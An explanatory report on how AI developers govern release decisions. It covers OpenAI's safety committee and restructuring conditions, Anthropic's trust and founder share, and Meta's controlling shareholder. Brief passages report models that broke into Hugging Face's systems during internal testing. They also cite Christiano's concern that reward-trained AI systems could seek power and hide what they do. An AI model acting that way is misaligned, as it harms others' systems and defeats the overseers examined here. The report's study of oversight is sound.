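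OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on board risk committees, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. The table gives the scores of five leading developers on this and related criteria.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
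| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

OpenAI's scores are the most lopsided. On paper, its board committee has strong powers to demand reports and overrule management, but the framework provides neither internal auditors nor an executive risk officer to tell the committee when to use those powers. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, has an officer and outside reviews but no dedicated board committee. Those reviews covered only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its models were safe.

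Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on protecting staff who speak up, at 90%. xAI and Microsoft scored 75% and OpenAI 25%. G42's results deserve some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

All these scores grade documents rather than conduct, so they are better evidence of what companies are willing to promise than of what their directors know. A company can publish a good policy and ignore it, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on its test results, despite having committed to share such results. Companies may also do more than they write down. Schuett noted in a 2022 article that Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, already had an internal audit function, so the 10% for Google DeepMind may partly reflect what its framework leaves out. The scores also don't measure whether an auditor is competent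 or a committee asks good questions.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the assessment was under way, and the scores reflect the later versions. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversaw its framework with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to know who should have told the board about a problem.

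On 28 May 2026, after the assessment, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, so the assessment's scores for that framework remain a reasonable guide.

Anthropic's scores are the most out of date. They refer to a May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and no longer commits Anthropic to pause unilaterally, a change the company explained publicly at length. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on how little risk Anthropic adds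 to what others already pose. The trust is a group of trustees without a financial stake who elect directors to Anthropic's board. An independent third party reviews the report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted".

Anthropic has since widened the trustees' role. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in place by July, lets the trustees request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, and it requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly. These provisions began with version 3.2 in April. They give people outside management some control over who checks the company's work. But the reviewers start with a report that Anthropic has written. Unless they can also examine the tests behind it, they may miss a bad result that Anthropic missed or left out.

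## Can OpenAI's rebuilt board stop a release?

OpenAI's rebuilt board can formally stop a release, and with much less upheaval than in 2023. The directors then had no regular way to block a model, so their strongest response to a chief executive they distrusted was to dismiss him. Today a small committee of directors can hold a model back without dismissing anyone, and its chair has testified that it has twice formally requested a delay. It is less certain whether the committee could stop managers who were determined to launch, because most of its known members also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to restrain.

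### From advice to a veto

By June 2024 OpenAI's board had grown to eight members, including Altman and D'Angelo from the old board, according to The Verge Today. The board had created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May. Taylor was named chair, and the other directors on the committee were Altman, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five of the company's senior technical staff also joined, including Pachocki, by then chief scientist. Six of the committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI, including Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was meant to examine. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, when the company had already begun training its next frontier model.

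Two directors with more relevant expertise joined the committee that summer. Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter is a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety and robustness of AI models. Altman was still on the committee when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment.

Altman left the safety committee in September (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the committee as an independent body of the board, chaired by Kolter. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman (ETCentric, *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee*, 2024). The committee could now do more than advise. In a paper for the Paris AI summit the following February, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority "to delay a release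 until safety concerns are resolved".

By then, OpenAI was trying to change the structure the committee depended on. It had raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. That December it proposed that a public benefit corporation run the whole business, while the nonprofit held a minority stake and gave money to causes such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no say over the safety of OpenAI's models.

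Two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, stood in the way of OpenAI's restructuring. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Critics wanted Bonta to go further, but OpenAI (2025) told him that month that many of their legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after both officials agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group.

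### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions, set out in a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) and in a Delaware statement with largely matching terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the Delaware statement.

The Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It also has the power to remove them, but not the sole power. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

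The other shareholders' power to remove a director is a weak threat for now. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If the Foundation voted to keep a director, about 90% of all the other shares would have to be voted for removal, which could not happen without Microsoft. The threat would grow if later share sales diluted the Foundation's stake.

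The Foundation keeps its special rights for as long as it holds Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give those up. Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry a vote on directors.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must "consider only the Mission". They may not weigh it against shareholders' returns or anything else, although the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to.

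The restriction applies only if a decision counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI hasn't published its definition of one. Suppose managers want to adopt a cheaper training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. They could present it as an engineering choice, in which they may consider profit, while a safety researcher would see it as the kind of decision the clause was written for. The committee has some ability to settle such arguments, because the clause expressly covers all the committee's actions and decisions.

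The committee's remit covers the development and deployment of models. The Foundation and Group must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own framework, so managers cannot avoid a halt by showing that they followed that framework.

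The wording is less clear about work done before release. Pausing a training run or an internal test could count as a safeguard, and the approval right seems broad enough to include it. But a manager could argue that halting a release is the most drastic measure the clause allows. The contract or a September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority may settle this, but OpenAI has published neither. The gap matters because the models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026 did so during internal testing.

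The committee's chair may attend every meeting of Group's board and its committees. The chair must also receive all information regularly shared with Group's directors, plus anything else they are given about safety and security.

This gives the chair the same standing as Group's directors, but it doesn't help if management tells none of them about a bad test. The outside directors already had the right to attend board meetings in 2023, and they complained about what they were told there. A clause on resources could be more useful, because it requires Group to give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and employees without charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this clause to have its own evaluators test a model before the committee votes.

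California Attorney General Rob Bonta gets at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control at OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special rights or a move out of the state. His office can hire experts to review these plans at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must also give notice before any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days.

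Senior Group executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None of the clauses specifically requires OpenAI to tell the attorneys general about a dangerous test result, a committee veto or a security breach, though they may learn about these at a quarterly meeting if somebody raises them.

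### A release decision, step by step

Suppose again that a model can carry out most of a serious cyberattack. OpenAI's evaluators report this, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends stronger protections before launch. Altman thinks the existing protections are good enough and rejects the recommendation, as the Preparedness Framework allows.

The decision then reaches the Safety and Security Committee. Its members might start by asking for more data, which is easy and delays the launch because they haven't finished their review. If the answers don't satisfy them, they can require the stronger protections or block the release. They must ignore the effect on OpenAI's revenue, however large. They also don't have to show that Altman misled anyone, the accusation that made his 2023 dismissal so hard to explain to staff.

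Altman could give the committee new evidence or offer a narrower release to vetted customers, which would probably resolve many disagreements. He could also argue that the matter is outside the committee's remit. If he released the model anyway, Group would breach its contract with the Foundation, which could sue Group or replace its directors. The California attorney general could take a breach of the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. But a court case would take much longer than a launch, and a company can't undo everything users have done with a released model.

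Management would be safer trying to win over the rest of the Foundation's board. The directors created the committee, and the California memorandum doesn't stop them from changing its members, as long as the chair stays off Group's board. They would have to give notice only if they changed the committee's authority. A chief executive who lost the committee's vote might therefore try to have its members replaced, and most of the directors he would need to persuade also oversee the business that wants the launch.

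Dismissing Altman over such a dispute would now be harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of Group's nonemployee directors to remove the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. The analysis comes from Schizer, Musk's paid governance expert. If nobody has left since OpenAI last announced new directors, Group has eight nonemployee directors, so three could block Altman's removal.

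The Foundation's board could replace Group's directors. Kolter has a vote on the Foundation's board but not on Group's. If replacing directors takes only an ordinary majority, the Foundation's board could appoint people willing to dismiss Altman even when Group's existing directors would not. But directors who had watched what happened in 2023 would need courage to remove several colleagues in order to remove him.

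Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit is the best evidence of how the committee works in practice. He said on 12 May 2026, as quoted by Not for Private Gain, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that its questions before the final review had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that management had not pushed back.

This is sworn evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But Kolter did not publicly identify the models or say how long the committee delayed them, so outsiders cannot tell how significant the delays were. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee's authority, or because it hasn't yet asked for anything very expensive. There is no public case of the committee refusing a release outright.

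### How independent are its members?

When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on Group's board. OpenAI says this overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. The argument has some merit, because directors who see the business up close may learn things that a separate charity board would miss, and OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 were badly hampered by how little they knew.

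But the Foundation's main power is to replace Group's directors, and with this overlap the directors would mostly be deciding whether to replace themselves. Three of the committee's four members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also sat on both boards, so they had to disregard shareholders' interests when they discussed a model's safety but consider them when they discussed its price. The California memorandum requires annual training on these duties, which Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver.

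Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two delays is at least some evidence that it had. OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

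Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. A majority of Group's directors must be independent, but Group's board itself decides whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment. If only executives are counted as non-independent, the board easily meets the requirement, because Altman is the only executive on it. A customer's chief executive may well want OpenAI to release its next model soon, though they have no obvious reason to want an unsafe one.

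OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake in Group at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. At that valuation, a delay that cut Group's value by 5% would cost the Foundation $6.5 billion on paper. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

*Not For Private Gain* argued that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed. The stake itself is the greater concern, because the warrant's payout depends on the share price in 2040, which a few months' delay to one model should barely affect. OpenAI responds that the stake aligns the Foundation's resources with the company's long-term success and will fund charitable work. The directors of a charity can't keep its earnings for themselves, so the conflict is milder than it would be for an investor. Still, a director who wants to fund medical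 research with the Foundation's shares has a legitimate reason to hope their price rises, and the committee's members are supposed to disregard that when they vote.

The financial interest would also give the board a reason to be cautious if a disaster threatened to ruin OpenAI, but less reason to prevent harm that fell mainly on outsiders and did not affect the share price.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and in early September 2026 *Not for Private Gain* found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Taylor at trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

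Taylor was right that the Foundation isn't a research laboratory, but his answer is still worrying, because a committee without analysts has to judge management's evidence mostly with the help of management's employees. The resources clause would let the Foundation fix this whenever its board chose. The agreement under which Group provides staff isn't public, so the Foundation may have borrowed some privately.

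OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely" benefits humanity, but a later filing omitted "safely." Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the changes to the mission statement "explicitly signal" that OpenAI puts profits above the safety of its products.

That interpretation relies heavily on a tax form. The directors are bound by the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the California memorandum left unchanged, and OpenAI had long described its aim publicly as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the same memorandum, OpenAI accepted a rule that puts the mission ahead of profit in safety decisions, which is stronger evidence of its obligations than a summary for the tax authorities. The wording still matters somewhat in practice. If directors may consider only the mission, and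 the mission doesn't mention safety, they have more room to argue that a quick release would benefit humanity.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's Class N shares could remain in place after a listing, and the memorandum protects them, but by early September OpenAI had not confirmed that the committee's contractual rights would also continue. A listed company would have a daily share price, so everyone could see how far its value fell after a veto.

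### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models.

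Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He fears that AI systems will soon automate AI research, so that each generation quickly builds a more capable one. He also thinks that because developers train AI systems to earn as much reward as possible, the systems could seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these figures are his personal beliefs rather than the output of a model.

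Christiano said he joined the committee because OpenAI could significantly reduce this risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He found the other members serious about the problem. He also wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that the committee's unpublished decisions don't yet meet.

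Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on Group's board, like Kolter. He can therefore hear what its directors hear without owing a duty to its shareholders.

The Foundation added that "as a Senior Technical Advisor", his government title, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal must apply only to his government work, because he couldn't do his committee work if he recused himself from everything related to OpenAI. It prevents him from assessing OpenAI or its competitors for the government while he helps to oversee OpenAI, but it also means that one of the government's most experienced evaluators can't work on its evaluations.

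If the committee's other members haven't changed, two of its five members now sit only on the Foundation's board, up from one of four. Kolter and Christiano would still need support from one of the three directors who sit on both boards to win a vote. Christiano's technical knowledge may matter more than his vote, because he can recognise a weak test and ask for a better one. But he can do that only for tests he hears about, and he is another part-time director on a committee that still lacks staff.

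Christiano's appointment may also meet one of the attorneys general's conditions. By late October 2026, the Foundation must have a second director who doesn't sit on Group's board. Christiano clearly meets Delaware's version, which requires two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means those who were directors when OpenAI signed in October 2025, one of them would still have to leave Group's board. The Foundation linked Christiano's appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general but did not say that he meets this condition.

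## Who controls the boards of Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI?

Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose most of its directors, and the seven co-founders control the election of the rest. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind each answer to a founder or a parent company. Their independent directors can question a decision but usually can't permanently change it.

Anthropic set out its current rules when it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. Anthropic priced them at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic warns these investors that they cannot change the outcome of a director's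 election "regardless of how they vote", quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to change who elects its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, directors tend to favour stockholders' financial interests because stockholders can remove or sue them and companies often pay them in shares. Becoming a public benefit corporation changes what directors must consider but doesn't remove those pressures. The trust weakens them by letting people who gain nothing from a higher share price elect some of the directors.

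Most trusts exist for the benefit of particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage to achieve a stated purpose. The company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public have no such right, although the trust exists for their sake. If the trustees were too lenient with Anthropic, those with the clearest right to sue might welcome that leniency.

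The trust's five voting trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic says the existing trustees elect new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The company therefore has a say in who oversees it, though no published rule gives it a veto. The short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the job, but a trustee who disagrees with the others also needs their votes within a year to stay on.

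Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, is a national security expert. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 as two founding trustees left, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, followed in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. If nobody has left since, these five make up the trust, and three of them have served less than a year.

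None of the five built a career on the technical safety of AI models. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, had that background, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since a former central banker or judge may be good at telling when a chief executive is avoiding a question but less able to notice that a safety test was too easy.

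The trustees' power over the board comes from a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who hold a majority of the board's seats. The share pays nothing and carries no vote on other stockholder matters.

Trustees also advise the company and receive advance notice of some major actions. For example, the certificate of incorporation in force in early October required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changed hands, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Notice gives the trustees time to intervene through the directors they elect, but it doesn't give them the right to stop the transfer themselves.

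Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no direct power to dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit points out, so they would have to work through the board. They can't tell their directors how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and must use their own judgment. But the trustees can replace a director whose judgment they no longer trust, which is probably enough to make directors consider their views.

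### The founders' share

The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the trust its Class T share but gave the founders no special votes. A lawyer who compared seven drafts for The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that a later one added a single Class F share. Two people familiar with the plan to give the founders supervoting power told The Information that it was partly a way to insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*).

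Founder LLC, a company the co-founders set up, holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors outside Class T. Its voting power adjusts whenever Anthropic issues more voting shares, so new investors cannot dilute it.

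Anthropic's seven founders can outvote all the other stockholders combined, though they own no more than about an eighth of the company. The holdings that Financial Express lists from the amended prospectus add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and shares that the founders do not own directly. Anthropic's value of about $1.1 trillion at the offer price implies roughly 13 billion shares outstanding.

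The founders must first agree among themselves. Each has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, so any four of the seven can direct it. The Amodeis would need two of the other five. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. A deadlock could occur if one founder abstained and the rest divided evenly, and public investors would then effectively decide the matter.

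According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The arrangement has no expiry date, but it begins to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it.

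Class A holders would then fill the seats the founders now control, and the trust would keep its own. Outside investors still couldn't take over the non-trust seats quickly. The board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a later Reuters report carried by KSL, so only about a third of the directors would face election in any year.

### The board's committees

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, which it lacked when SaferAI assessed the company's framework in 2025. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Trump. Narasimhan holds one of the trust's seats, and loops infers that Liddell does too. Narasimhan's experience is useful for the role because drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it. But both members are busy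 and neither is an AI specialist, so the committee will need a lot of help to judge a model's test results.

Reuters names the members of Anthropic's committee but does not mention any power to halt a release. OpenAI's committee has that power under its agreements with the attorneys general. If the full board must approve the recommendations of Anthropic's committee, the balance between the trust's directors and the founders matters more than the committee's title.

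Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for electing directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She is the company's president, the board's chair and the chief executive's sister. Independent directors still form a majority of the board and fill all the seats on its audit and compensation committees, according to Financial Express.

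Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of the company's directors, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports, citing CNBC. Anthropic created the trust as a check on the company, yet the trust's power allows an executive to help choose directors. She may even be able to help block one of the trust's candidates.

### Counting the votes

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Straits Times and The Tech Portal both report that the trust chooses four directors and other stockholders choose three. This matches the prospectus, in which the Class T directors are a majority. But the word "generally" in the description of the trust's authority allows for an exception, and one of the four seats seems to work differently.

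Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that Anthropic's trust elects three directors outright and other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. The account is weak evidence on its own because the site used software to help rewrite a CTV News story and rounded the founders' votes up to "fifty-one percent". But thezvi, who read the filing closely, also described one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others.

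If the account is right, the trustees cannot form a majority alone. If they conclude that a new model is too dangerous to release, they can ask their three directors to oppose the release and replace any who refuse. But when all seven directors attend, they still need a fourth vote, either from the seventh director or from a director the stockholders elected. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees cannot replace that person without the consent of a committee that includes Daniela Amodei.

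Dismissing Dario Amodei would also take four votes. Even if he left the room because of his personal interest in the result, the trustees would be no better off, because Delaware's usual rule requires a majority of the directors present, and a majority of the remaining six is still four.

If the trust's directors did find a fourth vote to dismiss a founder, the founders could not easily reinstate him, because their 50.1% of the votes doesn't let them remove Class T directors. A dismissed founder at Anthropic would therefore be in a weaker legal position than one who controls the election of the whole board.

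The seventh seat might also stay empty if the nominating committee rejected every candidate the trust proposed, which would leave three directors on each side. Under the certificate in force in early October, the chief executive breaks a tied vote unless he has a conflict of interest. If the new certificate keeps that rule, an empty seat would give Dario Amodei the deciding vote on most matters, including whether to release a model.

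For much of 2026, the trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors on Anthropic's board, although it was entitled to a majority. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. The chief executive held the tie-breaking vote during that time, but there is no public sign that he used it. loops' description of that version of the certificate includes no rule requiring the nominating committee's consent. If the trustees could have filled the seat on their own, they passed up a majority that may now require the committee's agreement.

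Without a tie-breaker, a motion fails if the vote is tied, so the effect of a tie depends on what the directors are voting on. Three directors can block a release that needs the board's approval, but they can't stop one that management can make unless the board intervenes.

Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees a stronger position when it requires both the trust and the board to approve a risk report. In those cases, the trustees can withhold approval without any director's vote. But this right comes from a company policy, and Anthropic has already revised important commitments in that policy, such as the one on pausing.

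| Decision | Can the trustees make it alone? | Whose agreement they need |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the three directors they elect outright | Yes | Nobody's |
| Fill or empty the seventh seat | No | The nominating committee's, reportedly |
| Replace the three directors whom stockholders elect | No | The Class F and Class A holders', who hold these votes |
| Dismiss the chief executive | No | At least one director beyond their own three |
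| Stop a release | Only where the safety policy requires their approval | Otherwise, at least one more director's |

### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees' rights depended partly on investors, because the original arrangement included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of them amend it. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Without those details, outsiders could not tell whether the trust would survive a serious dispute with investors.

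The certificate of October 2026 addressed part of this criticism. Loops found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust. Stockholders could turn the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. Any way of dismantling the trust against the trustees' wishes therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished at the time. A voting agreement that may restrict whom the trustees can elect was also unpublished.

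Under the prospectus, the power to overrule the trustees seems to have moved closer to the company. According to thezvi, the founders can now overrule them if the employees join in. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters and end when the Class F share ends. Those matters presumably include the trust's powers, since it's hard to see how else employees could help overrule the trustees. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

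Investors would find this route much harder to use than the old failsafe, because they would have to win over the founders, who have good reasons to keep the trust as a defence against investors. The trustees' position is weaker in a dispute with the founders, which is the dispute that matters most for safety. Employees would then decide the outcome. Many might take the trustees' warnings seriously, but they also work for the founders and own shares.

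OpenAI's staff had no vote in November 2023, but they forced the directors to reverse Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could do the same. A legal right to keep a new chief executive in place would be of little use if most of the researchers resigned. The public listing may make such a threat more credible, because employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. With that money, they could more easily afford to quit on principle, whichever side they take.

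During the OpenAI crisis, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, he recalled in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer was reassuring as a promise that Anthropic's directors would handle a dispute better. But some of the people asking were presumably worried that a board might dismiss a successful chief executive, which a board must be able to do for safety.

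### Will the trustees use their power?

The strongest argument for Anthropic's structure is that investors can no longer punish directors for being careful. Class A holders who dislike a costly delay can sell their shares, but they cannot remove the trust's directors or outvote the founders. Anthropic also warns buyers in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities in pursuit of its public benefit, so investors who object later will find it hard to claim they were not warned.

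The structure should also help Anthropic resist an unwanted takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, compared Anthropic with Twitter, whose directors had to choose between selling to Musk at a high price and resisting him. He told CTV News that a public benefit corporation's directors could have been required to consider more than shareholders' returns. Anthropic's founders and trustees could also keep directors who refused to sell. Gadinis still thought the trust could hold Anthropic to account on safety only to a limited extent.

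The founders' control also has both advantages and risks. The seven founders, who left OpenAI partly over its direction, have the votes to protect a cautious policy from investors, and none of them can change that policy alone. They have also promised 80% of their equity to charity. But each founder's listed holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so the 20% that each may keep was still worth about $4 billion. Outsiders must also rely on the founders to judge when commercial success serves the mission, and can't replace them if they judge poorly.

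The trustees are better placed to make that judgment impartially, but they were slow to appoint directors. The 2023 plan let the trust elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. By the end of 2025 the trustees had elected only Kreps, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the year to May 2024, so a lack of fundraising probably didn't delay the third appointment.

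The trustees may have had good reasons for taking their time, since few people know enough about AI, have no conflicting interests and are willing to oversee such a company. They may also have influenced Anthropic's decisions through private advice, though outsiders can't check this. The five-month vacancy after Kreps left is harder to excuse than the early delay, because by then Anthropic was preparing for the largest share sale in history.

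To use their votes well, the trustees also need to know when something is wrong. Anthropic's safety policy provides for briefings and outside reviews, which put them in a better position than OpenAI's outside directors were in 2023. But most of their information still originates with the company, and because they aren't directors, they lack a director's broad legal right to inspect records. A trustee who suspected that the company had left a bad test result out of a briefing would probably do best to ask one of the trust's directors to look for it.

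Anthropic's spending may make the trustees' job harder still. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Almost $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, which is roughly a year's revenue at the rate of the third quarter, when revenue was $17 billion. Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so one delayed model wouldn't bankrupt it, but a long pause might. The trustees own no shares, but they would still hesitate to elect directors whose caution could leave the company unable to pay its bills.

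### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder. His special shares carry ten votes each. In 2025 they gave him about 61% of the votes, although he owned less than a sixth of the company.

Zuckerberg could defeat a proposal on AI safety even if every other shareholder supported it. Meta resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years, according to The Straits Times, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The shareholders who noticed the problem had no way to make the company act, though a board without a controlling shareholder might have made the same mistakes.

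Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his shares to remove them and elect a board that would reappoint him. He would need only his own votes, whereas Altman needed his staff's support and a job offer from Microsoft to recover his post at OpenAI. Meta's directors are therefore unlikely to try, however much they disagree with Zuckerberg about a model.

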